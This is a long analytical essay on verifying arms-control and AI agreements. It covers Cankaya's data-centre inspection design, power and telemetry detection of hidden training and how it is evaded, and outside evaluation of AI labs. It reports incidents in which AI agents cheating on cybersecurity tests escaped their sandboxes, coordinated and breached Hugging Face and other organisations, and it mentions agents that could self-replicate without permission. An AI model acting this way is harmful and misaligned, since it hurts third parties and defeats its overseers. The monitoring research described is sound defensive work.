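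Wan and colleagues conclude that the politics of each negotiation explains such exceptions better than the danger of the weapons does. The United States and the Soviet Union had similar reasons to demand rigorous checks and similar power to insist on them. Treaties with many members lack that symmetry and tend to have weaker verification.

This is plausible and fits the biological case, but the scores do not test it because none of the six variables measures politics. The researchers also explained the exceptions only after finding them. A proper test would rate the political conditions before anyone looked at the scores. Small differences in score also mean little. The Antarctic Treaty lets its main parties send observers to any station at any time, yet it scores below a convention with no inspections.

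### What the scores leave out

Governments choose how much verification to accept, and the factors that influence that choice may also affect whether they comply. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union improved in the late 1980s, which made intrusive inspections easier to agree on and cheating less attractive. A researcher who compared treaties' verification scores with their violations could therefore attribute to inspections an effect that came from better relations.

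The data also omit failed negotiations. If ten pairs of rivals demanded strong inspections and eight of the talks collapsed, a database of treaties would contain only the two successes, and strong inspections would look easy to obtain. The 1963 dispute over test inspections and the 2001 biological protocol are failures of this kind.

The scores do not reflect what happens after governments sign a treaty, and this is the most serious gap for the first-step argument. New START would score 56.84 whether a year had many inspections or none. To measure whether regimes grow stronger, researchers would need yearly records of every regime's powers and practice, including regimes that ended, but neither sprint team compiled them.

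The successive US–Russian treaties are a rough substitute. Their scores rose from 53.74 for the INF Treaty (1987) to 58.69 for START I (1991), then fell to 56.84 for New START (2010). Most of the growth came before this series began, when the two countries moved from relying on satellites in the 1970s to admitting inspectors.

Vaynman and Volpe follow technologies over time, and their results suggest that a regime's prospects can change for reasons outside the regime. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles were kept in underground silos, unlike space rockets, so American negotiators stopped demanding inspections.

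Of the 24 technologies in the study, five changed category, and three of those (biology, spacecraft and drones) moved into the dead zone. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 had no verification provisions because American officials thought they could recognise a weapon in orbit. A decade later, a spacecraft that could repair a satellite could also destroy one, and talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly. Designers of a weak AI regime can't assume that they will be able to strengthen it later, because the technology may be harder to inspect by then.

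### New START after the inspectors left

Strong verification can also disappear. New START, one of the highest-scoring regimes in the database, allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year, but none took place for almost six of its fifteen years. The two governments suspended inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

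Some knowledge survives a break in inspections. START I expired in December 2009, and inspections under New START began in April 2011. After those 16 months, both countries still had experienced inspectors, written procedures and plans to resume. The present break has already lasted more than four times as long, and neither government has a date for ending it.

Nobody has measured how much skill the United States and Russia have lost. Satellite analysts still study Russian and American forces every day, so their expertise should last. The skills most at risk are those learned only at the other side's bases, such as how to handle a dispute with an escort or notice that a routine has changed. A manual can preserve procedures but not much of the judgement of inspectors like those posted under the INF Treaty, when about 30 Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for 13 years and watched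 what left its gates.

An inspectorate can lose expertise even while its work continues. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that a seven-year limit on employment caused a brain drain at the organisation that enforces the chemical weapons ban. They expect AI inspectors to be even harder to retain. International inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. If a first AI regime stopped its inspections for six years, many of its specialists would probably leave for industry, and those who returned would have knowledge that was several hardware generations out of date.

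## Prototypes and trial inspections

Specialists can practise inspections before a treaty exists, using mock weapons or a few racks of computers. These trials can test whether using verification tools exposes their faults and whether visible work attracts funding, as advocates of starting with weak verification claim. Britain and Norway rehearsed inspecting the dismantling of a nuclear warhead, and engineers have recently begun similar work on AI.

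### Dismantling a mock warhead

The UK-Norway Initiative (2012) has run exercises since 2007 on how to admit inspectors to sensitive facilities without revealing secrets, a practice known as managed access. Nuclear powers are also legally required to protect secrets about their weapons, because the NPT forbids them to help other countries build a bomb.

Norway and Britain swapped their real positions and played invented countries. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, played a nuclear power called Torland, and Britain played Luvania, which had none. A British team first visited in December 2008 to get to know the site. *Presentation on the UK–Norway Initiative on Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Verification* (Reistad, Burjan and colleagues, 2009) gave diplomats an early account of the lessons, along with observations from VERTIC, an independent group that specialises in verification. In June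 2009 the British returned to monitor the dismantling of a mock weapon, and the UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported on that visit to the 2010 NPT review conference.

The partners also developed an information barrier. A detector pointed at a warhead picks up a mix of secret and harmless signals. The barrier processes them inside a closed box and displays only a result the host is willing to share. The host has to be sure the box leaks no secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure it isn't rigged, so the two countries designed the hardware and software jointly.

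These exercises were limited because friendly countries were handling a fake weapon and neither had much reason to cheat. Yet trust was fragile even between allies. The United States and Britain sponsored a separate exercise in 2010 and 2011, which two scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory later reviewed. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, it showed that the participants' confidence in the process "could be easily disrupted".

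Britain took over as host of the UK–Norway exercises in 2010, and the planners paid more attention to how a site's safety and security rules affect an inspection, probably because those rules had turned out to matter more than expected. From 2013 the partners also used student exercises to study what makes inspectors confident. The UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom Norway Initiative further research* (2015) reports six of these, with participants from universities in six countries, including Russia and the United States. Work on the information barrier was still going on in 2015.

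The barrier's central problem, building electronics that two rivals can both trust, remains unsolved. Cankaya writes that nuclear researchers worked on it for three decades and failed at anything more complex than very simple chips.

### How Cankaya's system would check a data centre

His working paper of June 2026 tries to avoid the problem. Each side would trust only its own computers, and the parts that both sides have to trust would contain no electronics that could hide a trick. One such part is the optical splitter, which copies a light signal into two cables. The simplest kind is two strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

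Suppose that a user sends a request to an AI model in a monitored data centre. The check would work as follows:

1. **Capture.** The request and the model's answer pass through a network tap, a device that copies traffic on a cable. The cable is the only permitted route in or out for a guarded group of perhaps a few hundred AI chips.
2. **Fingerprinting.** The tap turns each slice of traffic into a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the data changes but does not reveal the data. A splitter sends the hashes to both sides, and the operator recalculates them to make sure that the tap sent nothing else.
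3. **Declaration.** The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest stating what each group of hashes represents, such as the answer to a numbered request.
4. **Random selection.** At any time while the operator still holds the data, the verifier can pick hashes at random. The operator must then put the matching data into a sealed room inside the data centre.
5. **Recomputation.** The room holds at least three computer systems, trusted respectively by the operator, the verifier and a third party. Each checks the data against the hashes and the manifest, then runs the work again.
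6. **Screening.** Software checks whether the work was allowed, for instance whether it used an approved model.
7. **Release.** The three systems compare verdicts, and nothing leaves the room unless they agree. If all is well, the verifier learns little more than which hashes passed.

Rerunning a large model takes fast chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. Each side would therefore pair a fast machine with a small, simple one. The simple machine gives the fast one the inputs but withholds the operator's claimed answer, so a compromised fast machine can't just copy it.

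The check fails outright if the operator cannot produce data that match a hash. If the rerun gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or the equipment may be faulty, so the parties must investigate. They must also investigate if the three systems disagree.

Random selection keeps the cost down. If a share p of the recorded work breaks the rules and the verifier checks n random samples, the chance of catching at least one violation is:

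1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95% chance of catching an operator that misuses 1% of its work, but only a 26% chance of catching one that misuses 0.1%. Raising that 26% to 95% takes 3,000 checks. These numbers hold for a data centre of any size, but the same percentage is more computing in a larger one. Misusing 0.1% means misusing the work of 100 chips in a data centre with 100,000, and of 1,000 chips in one with a million.

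The formula also assumes that every check of a bad sample reveals the violation. If only half of such checks did, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching an operator that misused 1% of its work.

### Which parts exist

The design is unfinished. Cankaya calls the paper a working draft, revised it after comments on an earlier version, and lists open questions under most of the components.

| Part | What exists | What is missing |
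|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial products, including 60 devices that capture traffic for Frankfurt's stock exchange | Proof that they work at AI data-centre speeds and withstand a hostile state |
| Fast hashing hardware | Research designs | A commercial product, as far as Cankaya knows |
| Filter that strips hidden signals out of traffic | A prototype at Rice University on a reprogrammable switch | A version with fixed circuits |
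| Exact recomputation of inference | A proof of concept on one small model | Software fast enough for routine use |
| Sealed room with separately trusted computers | Simpler systems for checking warheads | Engineering trials and deliberate attacks |
| Procedure for resolving alarms | The principle of escalating disclosure | Terms that two governments accept |

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready in weeks or months. No installed system has met these requirements yet.

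Amodo Design, the engineering firm prototyping much of this approach, has graded its progress. *Fides*, an open-source software simulation, reports the grades second-hand. It says they cover 17 areas of engineering work, with four active, six not started, seven not on track and one uncertain. Those add up to 18, so at least one figure is wrong, but most of the work was clearly either not started or not on track.

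### The H200 and H100 pilots

Amodo Design's pilot is the closest thing to a working version of Cankaya's system. Its announcement, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, describes network taps and recomputation on a rack of Nvidia H200s, a type of AI chip. The announcement gives no results or error rates. It lists claims that verification might test, such as that a set of chips is running only inference or that the model in use has passed agreed safety tests. Amodo asks governments and companies which claims matter most, because some tools can check only one claim.

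Lucid Computing, a start-up, has taken more care to separate the developer from the examiner. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers with eight H100 chips each, on which the company's tools will have to support three claims, the first about where the computing takes place. According to Amodo Design, a government pays for the red team that attacks the tools. The team works for the institute that hosts the servers, and it writes the test plan without showing it to Lucid Computing in advance. The team and Lucid Computing have agreed to publish the results even if the tools fail.

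This arrangement makes it harder for the partners to be lenient when testing a tool they want to succeed. But sixteen chips are a tiny fraction of a large data centre, and some problems appear only at scale, such as how to tap the enormous flow of data between chips during training. The red team also lacks the motives and resources of a hostile government, which the rivals in the 1988 joint nuclear experiment had.

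### How accurately can a verifier rerun the work?

Amodo's pilot uses DiFR to compare the original work with the rerun. Harmless rounding differences could hide real tampering. *DiFR* (2025) reduces this problem by using the same random numbers in both runs, so the answers are unlikely to differ if the operator is honest.

The DiFR paper tested whether the method would detect a provider that secretly stored the model's numbers at a lower precision of 4 bits each to save money. Within 300 tokens (word fragments), DiFR distinguished altered from honest output with an AUC above 0.999, which means it would rate a random altered output as more suspicious than a random honest one over 99.9% of the time. A variant that also records some of the model's internal calculations needed only two tokens.

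This result is impressive but narrow. It shows the method can recognise a degraded copy of a declared model, which is what a commercial customer worries about, but a treaty verifier would also worry about work the operator never declared. A verifier also cannot tell from an AUC alone how many false alarms to expect, because that number depends on the threshold the verifier sets for suspicion.

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) found that numerical errors grew as a verifier recomputed longer stretches of work, but stayed small enough to tolerate. Checking shorter stretches is more accurate, but during training it requires the operator to record its work more often. For inference, using higher-precision numbers cut the errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

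Cankaya would rather remove the differences than tolerate them. He proposes that the operator record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the work was divided among chips and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment during inference. With this information, he has exactly reproduced the results of a four-billion-parameter model, which is small by current standards.

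Exact results would make disputes rarer and leave less room to smuggle information out. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design that relies on limiting smuggling. The better a permitted computation predicts each token that leaves the data centre, the less hidden information the tokens can carry. An operator could still run forbidden work on its chips, but would struggle to get the results out.

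### Telling training from inference

Other researchers look for cheaper evidence in the chips' electricity use. During training, chips repeat the same cycle of calculations many thousands of times, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current flowing into a chip ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of computing. Their software distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference and made another 680 recordings. The 97% figure covers only undisguised work, so it does not estimate how well the method would detect disguised training.

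Software with an accuracy of 97% would also raise mostly false alarms when violations are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 recordings contained forbidden training, and the software misjudged 3% of the recordings with violations and 3% of those without, it would correctly flag 97 recordings and wrongly flag 2,997. Only about 3% of its alarms would be correct. Inspectors could use the alarms to decide where to look first, but not to support an accusation.

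*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a method that needs only one electricity meter for a whole facility, read at least twice a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1%. One of eight ways of hiding training worked, and its strongest form concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations.

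Monitoring for longer largely fixed this problem. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of these hidden runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In small-scale experiments, an operator hiding a run needed 93 to 267% more computing to train a model equally well. The meter is therefore useful even when it misses a run, because a cheating operator would need about two to four times as many chips for the same result. But the power data came from a simulation, and a real facility has faulty equipment, changing weather and many customers at once.

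Observing for longer also reduces false alarms to a number people can handle. If inspectors judged each five-minute period separately at a 1% false-alarm rate, one honest data centre would set off about three alarms a day. If they instead judged each full day as a whole at a 0.1% rate, 100 honest data centres would together set off about one alarm every ten days.

Chips also report on their own activity, and these reports are easier to collect than outside measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests whether they can reveal hidden training. Its data cover 93 training jobs (59 of them disguised), 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs of other kinds. The high share of disguised jobs makes this test set harder than most. The paper also cites an earlier tool that recognised inference with 87 to 93% accuracy but slowed the work so much that a commercial data centre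 could hardly use it. Because the operator controls the equipment that produces these reports, it can falsify them, which is partly why Gargiulo and Kulp measure electric current.

### Weaknesses and repairs

The most serious weakness is incomplete coverage. Neither Cankaya's design nor *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* covers secret data centres, so a regime would still need chip tracking, intelligence gathering or something as intrusive as whole-lab inspection to find them. Even at declared sites, Cankaya's system suits inference better than training. When thousands of chips train one model, the verifier must either guard all of them as a single group or sample the extremely fast connections between them. Amodo is studying whether optical splitters can work at those speeds.

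Ambiguous alarms are hard to fix because running more random checks raises the chance of a false alarm as well as the chance of catching a violation. If honest work fails to match in one sample out of 1,000, then 3,000 checks have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Exact recomputation should reduce these failures. But checking whether an AI model was helping with a forbidden activity requires software to judge the meaning of the model's output, and two honest judges may disagree. Cankaya wants tests to establish the usual causes of false alarms before any treaty relies on the system, but he has not worked out how governments would settle a disputed alarm.

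Leakage worries the operator more than the verifier. The verifier's computer in the sealed room would handle model weights (the numbers that make up a model) and customers' data. If it were rigged to cause disagreements, each one could send one bit of information outside. If the room performed 10,000 checks a day and the parties tolerated one unexplained fault in 1,000, ten bits a day could escape, enough to reveal a typical 256-bit encryption key in under four weeks. The parties would therefore need a strict limit on faults, and the verifier would have to build equipment reliable enough to meet it.

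Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it, could one day replace the sealed room, but they are slow. In one demonstration that Cankaya cites, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 3,000 proofs would occupy one chip for about 28 days, or 100 chips for just under seven hours. That is fast enough for occasional checks, but the proofs do not yet exactly reproduce how AI chips round numbers.

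Confidential computing has already limited leakage between parties on better terms. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports on a safety test of a Google model in which confidential computing kept the model secret from the testers and the test questions secret from Google.

The biggest change to the design has been in how it deals with untrusted hardware. Researchers have largely given up on a chip that everyone trusts, in favour of several machines that check each other. This works only if the machines don't share a flaw, so they need to come from different suppliers and run different software. Using several machines also means that guards must protect more equipment.

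Trials and tests expose weak tools, at least in the laboratory. Kimpson and colleagues found the gap in their own detector by attacking it, and longer observation narrowed the gap. But researchers did this work without a treaty, and Cankaya has revised his design mainly in response to written criticism. The record so far supports funding research and red teams. No weak binding regime has tried these tools, so there is no evidence that one would find more faults than researchers and red teams do.

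### Have the trials attracted money?

Cankaya argues that a clear technical goal helps with hiring and fundraising, and that the field of AI verification lacks one. A workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley was partly an attempt to provide it. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the participants mostly agreed on a first product to build. The more technical participants also became more interested in building small demonstrations, largely because ordinary components turned out to be good enough.

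The workshop report ends with an appeal for engineers, founders and donors, but it gives no figures for staff or spending before or after the event, so it does not show whether interest has led to funding. It also says that a community working on AI treaty verification hardly exists in mainland China, which is a serious gap for a system in which each side is supposed to bring computers it has built and trusts.

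There are a few signs of growth. Cankaya says that Amodo is expanding its engineering team. Amodo also runs a set of chips fitted with measuring instruments for security research. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites this set, so one company's equipment is starting to support other people's work. But the same few names appear throughout these projects. Lucid Computing offers researchers free access to a test site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. The site has one cabinet installed, and Lucid does not guarantee that it will contain any AI chips.

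Support came first here too, as it had with Project Vela. A government agreed to fund Lucid's red team before there were results to publish, and the Future of Life Institute initiated the Berkeley workshop before the participants had decided what to build.

A successful demonstration may still bring in more money. Showing this would require dated budgets or staff numbers from before and after a trial, and neither the workshop report nor Amodo Design provides them. For now, the claim that trials attract funding rests on the expectations of people who need the funding. Lucid's promise to publish failures will test the claim better, because a funder who reads that a tool broke may either pay to repair it or decide that the whole idea was premature.

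## Outside checks on AI companies today

Outsiders already check AI companies, although no treaty uses the tools that Amodo and Lucid Computing are testing. Government scientists test models before release, non-profit researchers read internal documents, and a few evaluators now work inside the companies. New York City has required audits of some hiring software since 2023. These arrangements show how a weak check on AI develops once people start using it.

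The lessons carry over only partly to agreements between rival states. An AI company operates under a government that can pass laws, demand documents and prosecute, and the United States can do none of this to China. Companies mostly fear that an evaluator will leak commercial secrets, while a state also has military secrets to protect. A check that fails on a cooperative company would therefore probably fail on a hostile state, but success with a company is weak evidence that the check would work between states. Most of today's checks are also closer to joint trials than to binding regimes, because the companies agreed to them and can withdraw.

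### Government tests before release

The US government tests AI models through a centre in the Commerce Department. The centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, so the centre now gets early access to models from all the major American developers.

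By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do, including tasks it would otherwise refuse. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

This gives testers deep access to a model, but not to most of what happens in the company. A test can show whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but not whether staff followed the company's safety rules during training or what the company does with the model internally. Outsiders also have little basis for judging the tests. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but did not publish it.

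More companies now work with the centre, but its independence has come into doubt. In spring 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as director after four days. He had given up his Anthropic shares to take the job, but White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to the company, with which they were in dispute. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that the centre's staff now answered informally to a White House office, although the centre is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. No law gives the centre permanent standing, so its staff would find it hard to refuse this arrangement.

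### METR's access from 2023 to 2026

Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a non-profit in Berkeley, has worked with AI companies long enough to show how access changes between generations of models. In 2023, while METR was still part of another organisation, its staff tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. They noted that nobody could reliably judge the version OpenAI was about to launch without testing it and trying to train it further themselves.

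Two years later, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR had much better access this time, but it was commenting on a case that Anthropic had written, and Anthropic made most of the evidence public anyway.

METR then began to gather its own evidence. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which each gave METR their most capable internal models and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the working notes a model writes before answering. It concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly, on a small scale, set up copies of themselves to run without permission, but that they could not make such an operation very hard to stop.

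The four companies had no right to approve the report, although they had that right under some earlier arrangements. But METR let any company withdraw without explanation until the company approved the use of its confidential information, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relations with the companies, so it contested relatively few redactions and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither well supported nor very relevant.

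Even limited access can let outside reviewers expose a bad argument. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report claimed that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own tests. It found Anthropic's original evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report in response.

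The deepest assessment so far ran from mid-August to late October. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview staff about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though METR's team had some disagreements.

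Private access gave outsiders a different picture. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version of the same report and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but it was more reassuring than the evidence behind it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

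Yet the public saw less of the evidence than it had after the spring exercise, when METR reported few redactions that mattered to its conclusions. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would show competitors how to go faster.

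That is a commercial version of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, with METR as the trusted third party. Two governments would first have to agree on a third party.

METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, although companies give it free use of their models. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months. This is better evidence that checking attracts money than anything from the hardware pilots. But those six months included the spring assessment and a series of alarming incidents in July, so it is unclear whether donors were responding to useful work or to visible failures.

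### The tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of a group of AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the agents were trying to cheat on the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company discovered on 20 July, four days after that disclosure, that its agents were probably responsible.

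According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, some as early as April. The models had reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed off. The public therefore learned about some of the unsafe evaluations months after they took place. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

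At both companies, the measures meant to keep tests away from the real world had failed. Test designers had assumed that an agent could act only inside its environment, and they could not tell from a cybersecurity test score whether this was true. OpenAI had also assumed that its agents were isolated from one another. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face incident and reported that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and about 700 had joined the attack.

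The companies first responded by stopping some work. In its August post on improving alignment and security, Anthropic said it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI also paused some of this training. Pauses give engineers time to repair faults, but someone still has to check whether the repairs work. The fourth disclosure doesn't settle the question, because incidents can be announced months after they happen. To measure improvement, someone would need to test the new environments deliberately and publish how often agents still got out.

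The incidents changed what evaluators look for. At the end of August, METR (2026) reported that after a first scan of its own evaluations, it had no evidence that agents had hacked anyone during them. In late July it had published a proposal for investigating such incidents, with access to transcripts, staff and the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour. METR went on to investigate Anthropic's incidents too.

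Evaluators also argued that the problem had started too early for them to catch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers usually examined the finished model shortly before release, while the dangerous behaviour had arisen much earlier in development. More tests of finished models would have missed it each time. Apollo, which began as a non-profit, was one of the groups that hoped to become embedded evaluators, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the incidents supports it.

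This gives some support to the claim that using tools exposes their weaknesses, because the faults appeared in real evaluations rather than in a workshop. But the existing outside checks did not find them. As with Iraq, a shock revealed the gap, and people already doing limited checks could then propose something stronger. California's attorney general has since sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a court orders the company to hand over its records, the lawsuit may reveal more about past failures than any voluntary check has.

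### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who have continuing access while models are in development. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same, with "employee-like access". No law required this, and each company chose its own evaluators and negotiated its own terms.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR, an outside evaluator, had started work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, the six team members have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto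 their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing what they cover.

Anthropic gives other outside evaluators less access and freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom afterwards. Weak checks could lead to stronger ones this way, but the company being checked decides which evaluators can do the stronger ones.

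Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture, which it will pay directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. Anthropic's criteria for evaluators include financial independence, and a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a lab they do other significant business with. Accenture would have more to lose than METR from a damaging report, though it may still do careful work.

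OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

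Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week study of OpenAI's own safety tests, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on requests for more access and can redact confidential information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although outsiders know least about these models. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

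Transluce states that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) agree. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

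Apollo Research can also publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can report the refusal. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the programme and thinks the assessors are good choices, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's promise. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

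OpenAI's pilots fall short of its September pledge, a warning that weak checks could become entrenched. The company presents the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord and, as Mowshowitz notes, does not mention the pledge. If OpenAI can meet one commitment with narrow access, it has less reason to fulfil the more demanding one. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, accused it of quietly abandoning an "awkward overpromise".

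But Apollo Research and Transluce won the right to explain in public what limited their work, which makes a weak check less misleading. Transluce will also list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Journalists, legislators and rival companies can then see where the check is weak and press for specific changes. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a second assessment with broader access in early 2027. If the second assessment has the same limits as the first, that will count against the claim that weak checks grow stronger.

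Evaluators disagree about what embedded staff should do with their access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that these staff test the developer's specific safety claims, as auditors do in other industries. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this is premature, because companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove and researchers do not yet agree on how to measure the danger of losing control of AI. She wants evaluators to investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the companies and the evaluators.

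Cotra is probably right about the present, since an evaluator who confirms a vague claim may only add to false assurance. An advantage of Apollo Research's approach is that a precise claim can later become a rule. Its pilot may help settle the disagreement, because it will test the claim that training did not encourage models to undermine their controls. If its team cannot state that claim in a form that could be proved false, Cotra's objection will look stronger. Anthropic's redactions are a problem for her own remedy, because they removed the kind of evidence she wants outsiders to see.

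### New York's hiring-algorithm law

The embedded pilots are too new to show what happens to a weak check over several years. New York City's Local Law 144, on hiring software, has a longer record. The city council passed it in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023. It is binding and carries fines, unlike the laboratory agreements.

The law applies to software that scores or ranks candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

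The audit is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the share of that group's candidates the tool selects by the share it selects from the most successful group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. The employer has to publish the ratio, but the law sets no minimum, so an employer can comply even with a very bad result.

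The department also defined the tools narrowly. A tool counts only if it replaces human judgement or substantially assists it, for instance because the employer gives its score more weight than any other factor. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether their software meets this definition, and they do not have to publish anything if they decide it does not.

Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked the results in *Null Compliance* (2024). They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found 18 audit reports, from under 5% of the employers, and 13 notices about the use of such tools. The employers without a posted audit were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used the software, others may have decided that the definition did not cover them, and others may have ignored the rule. The researchers called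 a missing audit "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell these cases apart.

A missing audit therefore provides almost no information, less than a clean report from a weak inspection, where someone at least looked. The problem is the law's scope. Regulators have no list of employers who use the tools, so they have nothing to compare the published audits with.

The New York State Comptroller's audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department received two complaints in that period. When the comptroller's staff made test calls about the law to the city's helpline, operators failed to direct three-quarters of the calls to the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

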